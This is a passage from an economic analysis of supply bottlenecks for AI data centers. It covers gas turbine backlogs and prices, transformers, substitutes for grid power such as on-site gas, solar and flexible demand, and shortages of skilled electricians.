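The queue of orders and reservations has since grown, from 83 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 122 gigawatts at the end of September, and GE Vernova (2026) expects at least 130 by the end of the year. The company shipped 5 gigawatts in the third quarter, and at that pace it would take about six years to fill the queue. If it meets its targets for 2028 and 2030, it would fill the 122 gigawatts by about the middle of 2031. That fits the dates it is selling, since it was taking reservations for 2031 in July (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog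 climbs to 116 GW*) and had sold several slots for 2032 by October.

Prices have risen steeply too. Strazik said in October that the price per kilowatt on 2026 orders would be about 50% higher than in 2025, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). The figure covers only GE Vernova and was given before the year ended. It also depends on which turbines customers buy, since a larger share of aeroderivatives (small turbines based on jet engines) helped raise the third-quarter average. Orders in that quarter cost a little over 20% more per kilowatt than those in the last quarter of 2025, so a good part of the increase probably came before 2026 began.

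This hasn't been enough to clear the market. GE Vernova signed 11 gigawatts of new contracts in the third quarter, more than twice what it shipped. But signings seem to be slowing. They came to 24 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025 and roughly 21 and 19 gigawatts in the next two quarters, judging by changes in the backlog. Higher prices and later delivery dates may be putting some buyers off, although a few large deals can shift any one quarter's total, and GE Vernova decides how many distant delivery slots to offer.

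The company aims to raise output from 20 gigawatts a year in late 2026 to 24 in 2028 (up 20%) and 30 in 2030 (up 50% from 2026). If the 50% price rise caused all of this increase, a crude estimate of the elasticity of supply is 0.4 after about two years and 1 after about four. The first figure is probably too high, because the company had announced the 24-gigawatt target before 2026 began, and the second depends on a target the company may miss. Goolsbee's "short-run" elasticity of 1 looks more like a medium-run one here.

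AI's share of the market is harder to measure. In March, data centers accounted for 10–15% of GE Vernova's turbine orders and about a third of its reservations, or around 23% of the two combined. Strazik expected them to make up close to a third of orders in 2026 and for years afterward. Ehsan reports that in October, about 20% of the company's roughly 100 gas customers were buying for data centers. All these figures leave out utilities that are buying turbines because a data center is about to connect to their grid. When an AI builder outbids one of those utilities, some of the power it displaces was meant for another data center.

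With a share of one third, an h of 0.5 and the two-year elasticity of 0.4, the elasticity facing AI builders is 2.2. Doubling their purchases would then raise the price by about 45%. Factories would supply a little over half of the extra turbines, and the rest would come from other customers, who would buy nearly a quarter fewer than before. With the four-year elasticity of 1, the price would rise by only 25%, and three quarters of the extra turbines would be new. The 45% is close to the increase that GE Vernova reported, which is encouraging, but the match is partly luck because the value of h is a guess.

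AI builders can easily afford increases of this size. Strazik puts the full cost of a new American gas plant at $2,500–3,000 per kilowatt, about a third of it for GE Vernova's equipment. A one-gigawatt plant would therefore need up to $1 billion of equipment, of which the 50% increase accounts for about $330 million if all of it is bought at the new price. Epoch AI put the capital cost of a gigawatt of compute at $44 billion, so the increase adds less than 1%. A utility that sells the electricity at regulated rates has more reason to hesitate.

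In March, the earliest available heavy-duty turbines from GE Vernova, its largest machines, were due to ship in 2029 and start running in 2031. A builder who reserves a slot for 2032 may wait until 2034. The factory's price therefore has almost no effect on how many new large turbines run within three years, and a builder who wants one by then has to get it from another customer.

Resale makes this possible, and rising prices make it lucrative, as with the turbine speculators Dylan Patel describes. Suppose a buyer reserves a $100 million turbine with a $25 million deposit, and a year later the same model costs $150 million. If the contract allows a transfer, the buyer could sell the slot for $75 million, triple the deposit. The builder who takes it over pays the factory the remaining $75 million and gets the turbine at the current price but years sooner. A builder in a hurry would probably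 pay more. The factory makes no extra turbine, and the gain goes to whoever joined the queue early. Resale also gives manufacturers another reason to distrust their order books.

Much of the money from higher prices is scarcity rent. GE Vernova added $8 billion of profit margin to its equipment backlog in 2025 and expected to add at least as much in 2026, mainly from gas turbines. In October it raised its forecast of free cash flow for 2026 to $16–17 billion. As of March, it planned to spend at least $11 billion on research and capital investment over the four years from 2025 to 2028. It has also doubled its share buyback authorization to $20 billion. Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy's profit margin more than doubled to 12.4% in the 2026 financial year and that the company announced up to €9 billion of additional buybacks. Part of the margin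 improvement came from its wind business, which finally broke even. Both companies can afford to build more factories and are deciding how much capacity they will want to own in the 2030s.

Their caution looks less unreasonable given how much capacity GE Vernova is adding in its existing buildings. It installed more than 200 new machines in its gas turbine factories in 2025 and planned about 200 more for 2026. According to Turbomachinery Magazine, much of the capacity needed for the 30-gigawatt target will fit on its current sites. The company plans to add four gigawatts of annual capacity by 2028, half of it at a French factory that needs more shifts and workers but hardly any new investment. That factory makes an older turbine of 60 to 100 megawatts, which data center builders now want because they can get it sooner.

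Builders are also turning to smaller machines. GE Vernova took orders for just over 60 aeroderivative turbines in 2025 and for 61 in the second quarter of 2026 alone. These typically produce 30 to 60 megawatts each, so that quarter's orders total roughly 2 to 4 gigawatts. Strazik also sees customers installing engines of around 10 megawatts to start operating early, then keeping them as backup once the large turbines arrive. Existing power plants can also produce more with upgraded parts, a business that GE Vernova expects to grow by at least 50% over the rest of the decade. An elasticity calculated from new heavy-duty turbines alone leaves out all of these sources, so it understates how much gas power a higher price can bring within three years.

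### Transformers

Large power transformers and distribution transformers have quite different supply problems. A large power transformer sits in a substation and connects a site to high-voltage lines. It can weigh hundreds of tons, engineers usually design it for a particular location, and winding its coils takes a lot of skilled manual work. A distribution transformer is much smaller and lowers the voltage to what a building or its equipment can use. Factories make these in larger numbers and to more standard designs, so they should be able to increase output fairly quickly by adding a shift or a production line.

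This suggests a higher elasticity for distribution transformers, though the numbers here are guesses. If e is 0.2 for large units and 0.8 for small ones, then with a 20% AI share and an h of 0.5, the elasticity facing AI builders is 3 for large units and 6 for small ones. Buying 10% more then raises the price of large units by 3.3% and small ones by 1.7%. A builder still needs both kinds, because distribution transformers can't replace the large one that connects the site to the grid.

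GE Vernova sells $200–300 million of electrical equipment for each gigawatt of data center, mostly transformers and switchgear (equipment that connects, disconnects and protects circuits) for the substation outside. The upper figure is 0.7% of Epoch AI's $44 billion per gigawatt, so builders have little reason to buy less when the price rises.

GE Vernova's electrical equipment orders for data centers rose from just over $2 billion in all of 2025 to more than $5 billion in the first half of 2026. At $300 million per gigawatt, that half-year of orders would equip about 17 gigawatts. The company is adding capacity at several of its transformer and switchgear factories, mostly by making better use of existing sites.

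A contract kept some of GE Vernova's transformers out of North America, however high prices went there. GE Vernova owned half of Prolec, a transformer maker with exclusive rights to sell the venture partners' transformers in the region, so GE Vernova's factories in Turkey, Indonesia and elsewhere could not sell there. The restriction looked fixed to customers, but it ended in February 2026 when GE Vernova bought the other half of Prolec.

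The relief is still slow. Strazik expected the change to bring American orders in 2026 but revenue only in 2027 and, more likely, 2028, because the foreign factories have few open slots. That implies a wait of one to two years or more, even from existing factories. Until those factories expand, a transformer sent from Turkey to Texas is one that another country's grid doesn't get. It would appear as new supply in American figures, much like the imports that House and colleagues found, but world supply would not have grown.

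GE Vernova may be able to add supply of distribution transformers by making Prolec's low-voltage designs at its other factories, which have never made such units. Strazik hopes to introduce them there between about 2028 and 2030, too late for sites that open in 2027.

Component makers can delay the rest of the industry. In October GE Vernova agreed to buy Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage equipment, for $9 billion. Trench's products include bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current through a transformer's metal casing. Strazik had said in March that the company wanted to buy parts of its supply chain so that its factories could fill orders more easily. Owning a bushing maker helps GE Vernova finish its own transformers, but it helps the market as a whole only if Trench makes more bushings than it otherwise would. If it doesn't, competing transformer makers may have to wait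 longer.

Solid-state transformers, which convert voltage with power semiconductors and are much smaller than conventional ones, could eventually ease the shortage. GE Vernova is developing one with a large cloud company and planned to deliver it in the fall of 2026. It expects the first orders in 2027 and revenue from 2028. These transformers might replace some of the distribution transformers inside a data center within a few years, but the large units in the substation will be harder to replace.

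## How far builders can substitute one input for another: the case of grid power

When factories can't make enough of an input in time, builders can still add compute if something else can do the same job. How much they can add depends on the elasticity of substitution, and small differences in it have very large effects.

### One fixed input in a growing industry

Economists often describe production with a constant-elasticity function. Let X be the scarce input and Z everything else, both measured as multiples of their starting amounts. Let a be the scarce input's starting cost share and σ the elasticity of substitution. Output, also as a multiple of where it started, is

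Y = [a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)·Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose grid power has a cost share of 10% and builders can never get any more of it. With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.1/X + 0.9/Z), where Y is output, X is power and Z is everything else, each relative to its starting level. X stays at 1. As builders add more of everything else, 0.9/Z shrinks toward zero and output approaches 1/0.1, or 10 times its starting level. For any σ below 1, the ceiling is (1/a)^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting level, where a is power's cost share. At a 10% share, the ceiling is the starting level itself when σ is 0, about 1.8 times that level when σ is 0.2, and 10,000 times when σ is 0.8. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or above.

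The scarce input becomes expensive long before output reaches the ceiling. If each input's price equals the value of an extra unit, the price of the scarce input rises by a factor of (Y/X)^(1/σ) relative to the price of compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, a fivefold increase in output raises that relative price 25-fold. Measured in units of compute, spending on the scarce input grows 25-fold while total spending grows fivefold, so the scarce input's share of costs rises from 10% to 50%. Builders also need nine times as much of everything else to make up for the missing power. If the price of everything else hasn't changed, each unit of compute now costs 3.2 times as much.

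Few companies could pay that. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure bill, so its cost per unit of compute could rise 72% before the bill exceeded revenue. The table shows how far output can grow before cost rises by that much.

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output | Output when compute costs 72% more | Scarce input's cost share at that point |
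|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 48% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.1 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 14 | 19% |

A hard limit and a premium are therefore two ends of one scale. At an elasticity of substitution of 0, a higher price for the scarce input only makes its owners richer. At 0.8, the industry can grow fourteenfold on the same amount of grid power and still cover its costs. Between those values, builders pay a premium that starts small and eventually becomes unaffordable, and how much they have built by then depends on the elasticity.

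### An earthquake and a gas cutoff

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 closed Japanese factories, ports and power plants, and cut off the supply of Japanese parts to American companies. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, studied how well those companies coped. They focused on the American subsidiaries of Japanese firms, where imports from Japan made up nearly 22% of input costs on average, compared with about 1% at other firms. Because monthly figures for these companies' output don't exist, the researchers used their exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in.

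Output fell almost exactly in proportion to imported inputs, and without a lag, as it would if the elasticity of substitution were zero. In a fuller model of production, the subsidiaries had an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese materials and other materials, and only 0.03 between materials as a whole and the combination of labor and capital. Other companies that used Japanese materials could substitute somewhat more easily, with an elasticity of 0.42 to 0.62 between Japanese and other materials.

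These numbers are very low, but they come from a disruption that everybody expected to end. Imports were back to their earlier trend by October 2011. A carmaker has little reason to redesign a part or approve a new supplier if the old supplier will be shipping again in a few months. Boehm and colleagues themselves warn that an elasticity is specific to the period and kind of shock in which it was measured. A developer who faces a seven-year wait for grid power has much more reason to look for an alternative.

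Germany's loss of Russian gas lasted longer and affected a whole economy. Russia supplied about 55% of German gas before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within two weeks of the invasion, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight co-authors forecast that a complete cutoff would reduce Germany's output by 1–3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations estimated the loss at 6–12%, and the chief executive of the chemicals company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy".

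*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), co-written by two of the forecasters, reviews how their forecast held up. It explains the core of the argument with the same production function as above. Gas was about 1% of German spending. Losing 20% of the gas would reduce output by 20% if the elasticity were zero, but by only 2.7% if it were 0.05.

Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany in stages from June 2022 and stopped those through the main pipeline at the end of August. Over the nine months from July, Germany used 20% less gas than in the same months of earlier years, and its industry used 26% less. The country's economic output fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries dropped by close to 20%, but the rest of German industry barely shrank, because companies could import the products that took the most gas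 to make. BASF, for example, cut ammonia production in Germany and made ammonia at its plants abroad, including in the United States.

The strongest critic was Tom Krebs, whose own earlier estimates were among the highest. Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, argues that output should be judged against the strong pandemic recovery forecasters had expected, not by whether it stayed flat. Krebs finds that output was 4.3% lower and real wages 3.4% lower than forecast in spring 2022. Real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950. Krebs also says the much higher estimates described a physical gas shortage, which Germany avoided through government decisions and luck.

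A comparison is needed, and the loss in wages was serious. But Krebs counts everything that followed the invasion as a cost of the energy crisis, including uncertainty and higher interest rates. Krebs also values the damage at €100 billion, which is between 2% and 3% of Germany's annual GDP, so 4.3% is probably the year-end gap, not the year's average. By either figure, the loss was far smaller than the 20% that fixed proportions would have produced.

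James Hamilton, an economist who commented on the paper by Moll and colleagues, objected that its model assumes all workers and machines stay in use when gas runs short, which rules out a recession. He still agreed with most of their account, and thought the biggest reason for the mild outcome was that Germany didn't have to adjust alone. The lost Russian gas equaled 41% of Germany's earlier consumption, and extra imports from other countries replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points.

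German spending on gas rose from about 1% to about 4% of national expenditure while consumption fell by a fifth, which means the price rose roughly fivefold. Those figures imply an elasticity of about 0.14, though this is a crude estimate because public appeals to save gas also reduced consumption. If power makes up 10% of an industry's costs, an elasticity of 0.14 would let the industry grow by no more than about 45% on a fixed supply of power. The ability to use less gas helped Germany cope with losing a fifth of it, but a similar ability to use less power wouldn't get AI builders anywhere near a fivefold expansion. For that they need other sources of power, just as Germany got gas from Norway and from tankers of liquefied gas.

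### Why time and scale change the answer

Elasticities rise with time. A glassmaker can't switch a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but it can within months, and at least one German company did. Elasticities are also higher when you look at a larger part of the economy. Moll and colleagues cite the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who showed in 1955 that firms that each use inputs in fixed proportions can add up to an economy with an elasticity of 1. When an input becomes expensive, customers move to the firms and products that use less of it, even if no firm changes how it produces things.

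A data center needs power and chips in nearly fixed proportions. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chips become roughly 40% more energy efficient each year, but demand for compute has grown faster than that. Builders have much more freedom in choosing the source of that power, because a server runs just as well on a kilowatt from an on-site engine as on one from the grid. For a builder with a year or two to prepare, the elasticity of substitution between grid power and on-site power is probably well above 1. In that case grid power itself doesn't cap the buildout, and the constraint depends on how much on-site power builders can get, how fast, and at what price.

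Going up a level can also make substitution look easier than it is. BASF used ammonia made with American gas instead of German gas, which solved Germany's gas shortage but would not have solved a worldwide one. Similarly, a developer can move from a crowded grid to one with spare capacity, but if every developer does this, the spare capacity runs out.

### On-site gas

Most on-site power plants burn gas. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) compares the options by how soon they can run after a firm order.

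| Source | Months from order to operation | Capital cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | about 3 | $3,000–4,000 |
| Gas engines | 12–24 | $1,700–2,000 |
| Solar panels, without batteries | 18–36 | $1,150–1,600 |
| Large combined-cycle gas plants | 36–84 | $2,300–2,500 |

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they make little noise or pollution and are easier to permit. They are by far the fastest choice but cost about twice as much as gas engines. Combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to drive a second turbine, waste much less fuel but can't be ready in time for any site due to open soon.

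Rabobank estimates that power from on-site gas costs $100–165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90–95 from the grid. Spare equipment accounts for part of the difference. A site without a grid connection has no backup when an engine fails, so developers install 40–65% more capacity than they need. Supplying a gigawatt with 2.5-megawatt engines requires 400 running engines and another 160 to 260 in reserve.

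The premium is therefore between $5 and $75 per megawatt-hour. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site implies consumption of about 7 million megawatt-hours a year, so going without the grid adds between $35 million and $530 million to the annual bill. Even the upper figure is only 6% of the site's total cost. A compute rental company loses about $375 million for each month of delay, so opening six weeks sooner pays for a year of the highest premium, and opening 14 months sooner pays for ten years of it. Rabobank says grid connections take three to seven years, so on-site gas can be worth the money even if the site never gets one.

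Some data center developers are substituting on-site gas for grid power. According to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which cites the research firm Cleanview, US data centers have 4.9 gigawatts of on-site gas in operation and 15.8 gigawatts under construction. Announced plans come to more than 115 gigawatts.

Forecasts of how much on-site generation developers will build differ widely. Rabobank quotes S&P Global Energy, which expected 22–32 gigawatts by 2030 after checking which projects had permits, equipment and fuel. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028, and put the potential market for on-site generating equipment above 50 gigawatts a year by 2029. The S&P range looks too low, because plants already running or under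 construction total 20.7 gigawatts and there are four years left. The higher forecast counts equipment, which would include spares, but it still requires the industry to install in one year more than twice the capacity it now has running or under construction.

Whether builders can do that depends partly on who makes the equipment. Heavy-duty turbines are sold out for years, as the GE Vernova backlog shows, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that doing without them "proved far easier than many had feared". Makers of engines and fuel cells, such as Wärtsilä, Bergen Engines and Bloom Energy, took many of the orders. The South Korean company Doosan Enerbility sold its first turbines for US data centers in late 2025, to xAI. An analyst who counted only the three large turbine makers would have missed these suppliers. This is the best single example in the buildout of an elasticity that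 is higher when more makers and types of equipment are counted together.

On-site gas has its own bottlenecks, though. It needs pipeline capacity, air permits and people who know how to run a power plant. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reported in October that developers, lacking maintenance expertise, were damaging turbines and calling power companies for help. Projects are also exposed to jumps in gas prices, a risk Anthropic described in its stock market filing. xAI has run dozens of turbines in Memphis since 2024, some without permits, and is still in court over it. Fuel cells avoid some of these problems but make up only 0.8 gigawatts of announced capacity, because few factories produce them.

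Some of the largest companies have been reluctant to use power from outside the grid. In March, Fortune (2026) reported a forecast that growth in capital spending at the biggest data center developers would slow to 58% of the previous year's growth, partly because Google and Meta preferred to wait for the grid. October guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft implies a much milder slowdown, from 84% growth in 2025 to 74–79% in 2026. Meta has also not waited for the grid everywhere, since it has 400 megawatts of dedicated gas plants for a site in Ohio.

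### Solar with batteries

Solar is the one large source of power whose equipment isn't scarce. Epoch AI put US panel manufacturing capacity at 55 gigawatts a year in mid-2025, more than the country was installing, and developers can also import panels. A site that combines solar panels, batteries and a little gas for backup could start operating in about two years without a grid connection. One study found room for more than 1,000 gigawatts of such sites in the US Southwest.

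Because the sun doesn't always shine and a data center runs all night, Epoch AI divides solar capacity by five to get the data center capacity it can support. One gigawatt of compute would then need 5 gigawatts of panels on about 150 square kilometers, two and a half times the area of Manhattan. At Rabobank's prices, the panels alone would cost $5.8–8 billion. That is roughly two to three times the price of gas engines, including spares, although the engines also need fuel for as long as they run. The cost of the panels, excluding batteries, equals 13–18% of the $44 billion it costs to build a gigawatt of compute.

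AI labs could afford to run data centers mainly on solar power and batteries, but most builders have cheaper ways to get power just as quickly. Developers have announced about 22 gigawatts of solar, wind and storage for data center sites, but when Epoch AI surveyed the options in December 2025, it knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by solar. The scarce inputs are land, permits and installation. Batteries could also become scarce, since US battery capacity grew by only about 20 gigawatts in a year and data centers would compete for them with the grid and electric cars.

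For now, solar is more useful when combined with gas. Panels that cover the daytime load reduce fuel use and engine wear, and the gas engines can run when there is little sun, so the builder doesn't have to buy enough batteries to last a cloudy week.

### Flexible demand

A grid has to be large enough for the hottest afternoon of the year, so it has plenty of spare capacity most of the time. A data center that agrees to cut its consumption when demand peaks can use that capacity without a new power plant. Epoch AI cites a study that found room for 76 gigawatts of new load on the US grid if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, and 126 gigawatts if they cut it by 1%. In the 0.25% case, the cuts are spread over about 85 hours a year and mostly partial.

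Brief pauses in computing would cost operators very little compared with their revenue. A gigawatt of inference compute that earns $50 billion a year would lose about $125 million, and a company that rents out the same capacity at $13 million per megawatt would lose about $33 million. Operators already know how to pause and restart work because chips often fail during large training runs. A company that serves customers around the clock would find pausing harder, unless it can shift requests to another site.

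Prices in the largest US grid region show how valuable those few hours have become. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available at peak demand. Rabobank reports that the price in the auction for 2027–28 was $333 per megawatt-day, up from $29 two years earlier, and that PJM still fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reserve target. Without a regulatory cap, the price would have reached almost $530. An elevenfold increase in two years produced too little new supply, so the elasticity of supply was close to zero. Even so, at $333 per megawatt-day, a gigawatt costs $122 million a year, or 1.4% of what the data center costs to run.

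In models of the whole grid, too, existing plants are used more heavily. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026) compares a baseline in which data centers use 10% of US electricity in 2030 with a scenario in which they use 14%. In the higher-demand scenario, almost no additional power plants open by 2030 because of equipment backlogs and connection queues. Existing coal and gas plants run for more hours instead and supply 55–85% of the extra electricity. By 2035, developers add a great deal of new solar or gas, depending on which is cheaper.

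Flexible demand depends on agreements between grid operators and data centers, and these are scarce. The operator has to believe that a data center will switch off when asked, and the two sides have to settle who gets cut first and what they get in return. PJM proposed letting data centers skip its capacity charges if they accepted power cuts in an emergency, with compulsory cuts if too few volunteered. Data center companies objected that other customers faced no such obligation. Google has signed flexible-demand agreements in Indiana and Tennessee, but they cover far less than 76 gigawatts, and Epoch AI admits that nobody knows how the method would work on that scale. The 76 gigawatts is also an estimate of spare capacity across the whole grid, so a particular site may still need a new line or substation before it can use any of it.

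### Moving somewhere else

A builder who can't get power in one place can look elsewhere. This costs little, and some sites are available immediately. According to Rabobank, the utility AEP Ohio told PJM in late 2025 that until the end of 2031 it could not reliably serve any of the 13 gigawatts of new data centers planned in its territory. Developers of those data centers have a strong reason to build in Texas instead if they can.

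Builders who can't get enough grid power in one place can build in another, and many have. CSIS reported that 29 states were on track to more than double their data center capacity, and that Louisiana and Mississippi had attracted multi-gigawatt projects after starting from nothing. Training is the easiest work to move because the chips' distance from customers matters little. Services that have to respond quickly are harder to move, and CSIS expects Virginia to keep growing despite its queues for power, partly because of its fiber connections. It projects that nine states will have 70% of US capacity in 2030.

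Very large training runs may need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue, which limits the choice of sites. Epoch AI thinks companies could split such a run across several locations. A builder that moves can't take the local workforce along, and a good site needs a pipeline or a strong transmission line, as well as neighbors who will tolerate it. Moving also doesn't increase the total supply of power, so it works only as long as some regions have unclaimed capacity.

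### Months or years?

Epoch AI added up these options in December 2025 and concluded that the United States could supply the 100 gigawatts that AI might need by 2030. It counted more than 200 gigawatts of gas turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, 40 gigawatts of data center capacity supported by solar, and at least 76 gigawatts from flexible demand. Advanced geothermal power might add 40 gigawatts by 2035. The estimate that power problems would delay construction by months is based on this list.

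Much of the capacity on the list already has other buyers. The 200 gigawatts of turbines is what the two companies plan to make for the entire world, and the United States accounts for 20–40% of their revenue. If American customers get that share of the turbines, they receive 40–80 gigawatts, of which grid planners would count about 80% as dependable. If data centers take a third of that, they get 11–21 gigawatts. Epoch AI recognizes this and suggests that AI companies could buy turbines from other customers, but those purchases wouldn't add to the total supply. The solar figure has the same problem, because it assumes that every panel installed in the country for five years goes to AI. Flexible demand is the largest item that doesn't have to be taken from other buyers, and it is the least tested. Engines and fuel cells, which the inventory mostly leaves out, would raise the total.

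The construction record in 2026 so far fits the estimate fairly well. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30–50% of the year's data center projects would be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Delays were already common in 2025, when 26% of planned projects ran late and another 10% quietly changed their dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Later in 2026, satellite images suggested that about 40% of US sites might miss their deadlines by more than three months, though the companies denied it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*.

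In June, SemiAnalysis dismissed the talk of mass delays. Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they lease. This is compatible with Sightline's account, because Sightline compares construction with what developers announced, and many announced projects were never likely to open on time. A forecaster who left those projects out, or assumed from the start that they would be late, would not need to revise the forecast when they slipped. Once construction is well under way, it seems normal for a site to open a few months late but rare for it to open years late.

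This is weaker support for substitution than it seems. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect US data centers to add 21 gigawatts in 2026. Even if all 4.9 gigawatts of on-site gas in operation had started up this year, it would have supplied less than a quarter of that. Most new sites still run on grid power, presumably through connections requested years ago. The same researchers expect annual additions to reach 84 gigawatts by 2030, when far fewer builders will have an old connection to use. The 15.8 gigawatts of on-site gas under construction will be the first large test of whether developers can build and run their own power plants on schedule.

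## Electricians and other skilled trades

A developer who builds a gas plant on site instead of connecting to the grid also needs workers to build it. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates five person-years of labor for each megawatt of data center and six for each megawatt of generation, so a site with its own power needs more than twice the labor. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), which covers all kinds of construction, 81% of firms with openings for electricians had trouble filling them, the highest share for any trade.

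Higher pay can staff a single site with electricians in weeks, because electricians can travel and work longer hours. Training new ones takes four or five years.

### What higher pay brings, and how soon

Overtime takes only days to arrange, and the boom has already brought union electricians plenty of it, according to *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026). At time and a half, a crew that goes from 40 to 60 hours a week does up to 50% more work for 75% more pay. The crew can't repeat that increase, and tired people work more slowly and make more mistakes.

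A contractor can bring in workers from elsewhere within weeks. HR Dive reports that DPR Construction, one of the main contractors at Abilene, offers living allowances, travel stipends, relocation bonuses and higher pay. *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (Bernstein, 2026) describes how the electrical contractor Rosendin staffed its West Texas sites with workers from 37 states. Licensing slows this down. Most states require electricians to have a license, one state's license isn't always valid in another, and only fully trained electricians may work on live circuits.

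Some sites need traveling workers for only part of the job. YazdanPanah (2026), in *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn't Power, It's People*, modeled a 64-megawatt data center in the Midwest. The local labor market could supply most of the 300 workers needed on average, but not enough specialists for a peak of 750. Traveling crews can cover such peaks if the peaks come at different times in different places.

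Hiring from other kinds of construction takes weeks to months, and some workers are available. Over the past year, 37% of firms in the contractors' survey cut their workforce by at least 5%. Specialist contractors working on nonresidential buildings added 80,600 jobs in the year to November, while those working on houses lost 27,800, according to official figures in *The economy’s thirst for data centers is using up workers homebuilders need* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Employment across the two groups grew by 52,800, so at least some of the new workers came from outside both.

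New workers are less useful at first than experienced crews. In *Data centers dominate Georgia construction, creating new labor pressures* (Hansen, 2026), Boyd Worsham, who runs a construction training organization, said that data center sites overwhelm even someone with 45 years in the industry. He also said that contractors are sending people there who have never worked in construction.

Former electricians could return within months, and others could put off leaving. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 72,700 openings for electricians a year but employment growth of only 75,900 over ten years, so roughly 65,000 openings a year come from people retiring or changing occupation. If better pay persuaded one in ten of them to stay another year, the country would have 6,500 more experienced electricians. It is less clear how many would come back after leaving. According to CSIS, many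 construction workers retire in their late fifties because the work is physically hard, and higher pay does little to change that.

Immigration could bring in trained people within a year or so if the law allowed it, but builders can't get around visa rules by raising wages. Only 10% of construction firms used temporary work visas in 2025, according to an earlier survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, and a foreign electrician still has to get an American license. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration's immigration crackdown had largely cut off a traditional source of construction workers, and 16% of firms in the 2026 survey said their subcontractors had lost workers to immigration enforcement.

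Apprenticeships are the slowest route and the only one that adds large numbers of American electricians. Apprentices spend about 2,000 hours a year on the job for four or five years, so someone who starts in December 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031. They do useful work long before then, but under supervision, and many states limit the number of apprentices for each fully qualified electrician, or journeyman. Under a one-to-one limit, a contractor with 100 journeymen and 40 apprentices on a site can add 60 apprentices, which makes the crew 43% larger. After that, each additional apprentice requires another journeyman.

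Higher pay on construction sites can slow training by drawing instructors away. CSIS considers the lack of instructors arguably the most acute constraint on expanding apprenticeships. Electricians with data center experience may earn $80,000–120,000 a year in the field, while instructors often earn $50,000–70,000. AI companies could easily close that gap, since paying 1,000 instructors an extra $50,000 each would cost $50 million a year. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) reports that Meta's training academy for data center workers has a budget of $115 million. That is about a quarter of one percent of the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity. But money spent on training now will produce few fully qualified electricians before 2030.

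### A few percent, or triple?

In November the accounting firm KPMG reported that pay at nonresidential electrical contractors rose 6.7% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, against 2.6% at residential ones. The gap was the widest since at least 2000. KPMG also looked at the 12 states where developers are building the most data centers. Weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling technicians in those states grew by almost 7% a year from early 2024 to early 2026, Osmonbekov reports, compared with an average of about 4% across all American industries. Over two years, that difference adds up to about 6%.

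The same trades in the other 38 states would have made a better comparison. Weekly pay also rises when people work longer hours, so some of the increase may come from overtime rather than higher hourly rates.

Around Abilene, the premium is reportedly much larger. Scotty Wristen, a master electrician there, told CNBC that data center jobs pay at least three times what Wristen can offer, and that one local company lost 42 workers in a single day. Voltgrid News points out that the pay comparison comes from this one account, and Wristen is an employer who has lost staff to the data centers.

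The claim is plausible if it refers to weekly income. An electrician on $30 an hour, close to the national median, earns $1,200 for a 40-hour week. Suppose a data center offers $42 an hour for 60 hours, with time and a half after the first 40, plus $100 a day for lodging. That comes to $3,640 a week, about three times as much, although the hourly rate is only 40% higher.

Premiums of this size barely raise an average. If 98 of 100 electricians get a 2.6% raise and the other two triple their pay by moving to data centers, the average rises by about 6.5%, close to KPMG's 6.7%. If ten had moved instead, each would need a raise of about 44% to bring the average increase to 6.7%.

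Local premiums also depend on how many electricians already live nearby. Crusoe, which is developing the Abilene site, thanked the 7,000 workers who came to the site every day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. That is far more than a small city can spare, so most had to come from elsewhere. Travel allowances and bonuses let contractors pay new arrivals much more without raising everyone's base pay. Oxford Economics finds that construction costs in the major data center markets are rising about twice as fast as nationally, though that includes materials.

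### How many electricians a gigawatt needs

CSIS estimates that building a megawatt of AI data center capacity takes about 1,800 electrician-hours. If each electrician works 2,000 hours a year, a gigawatt needs about 900 electricians for one year.

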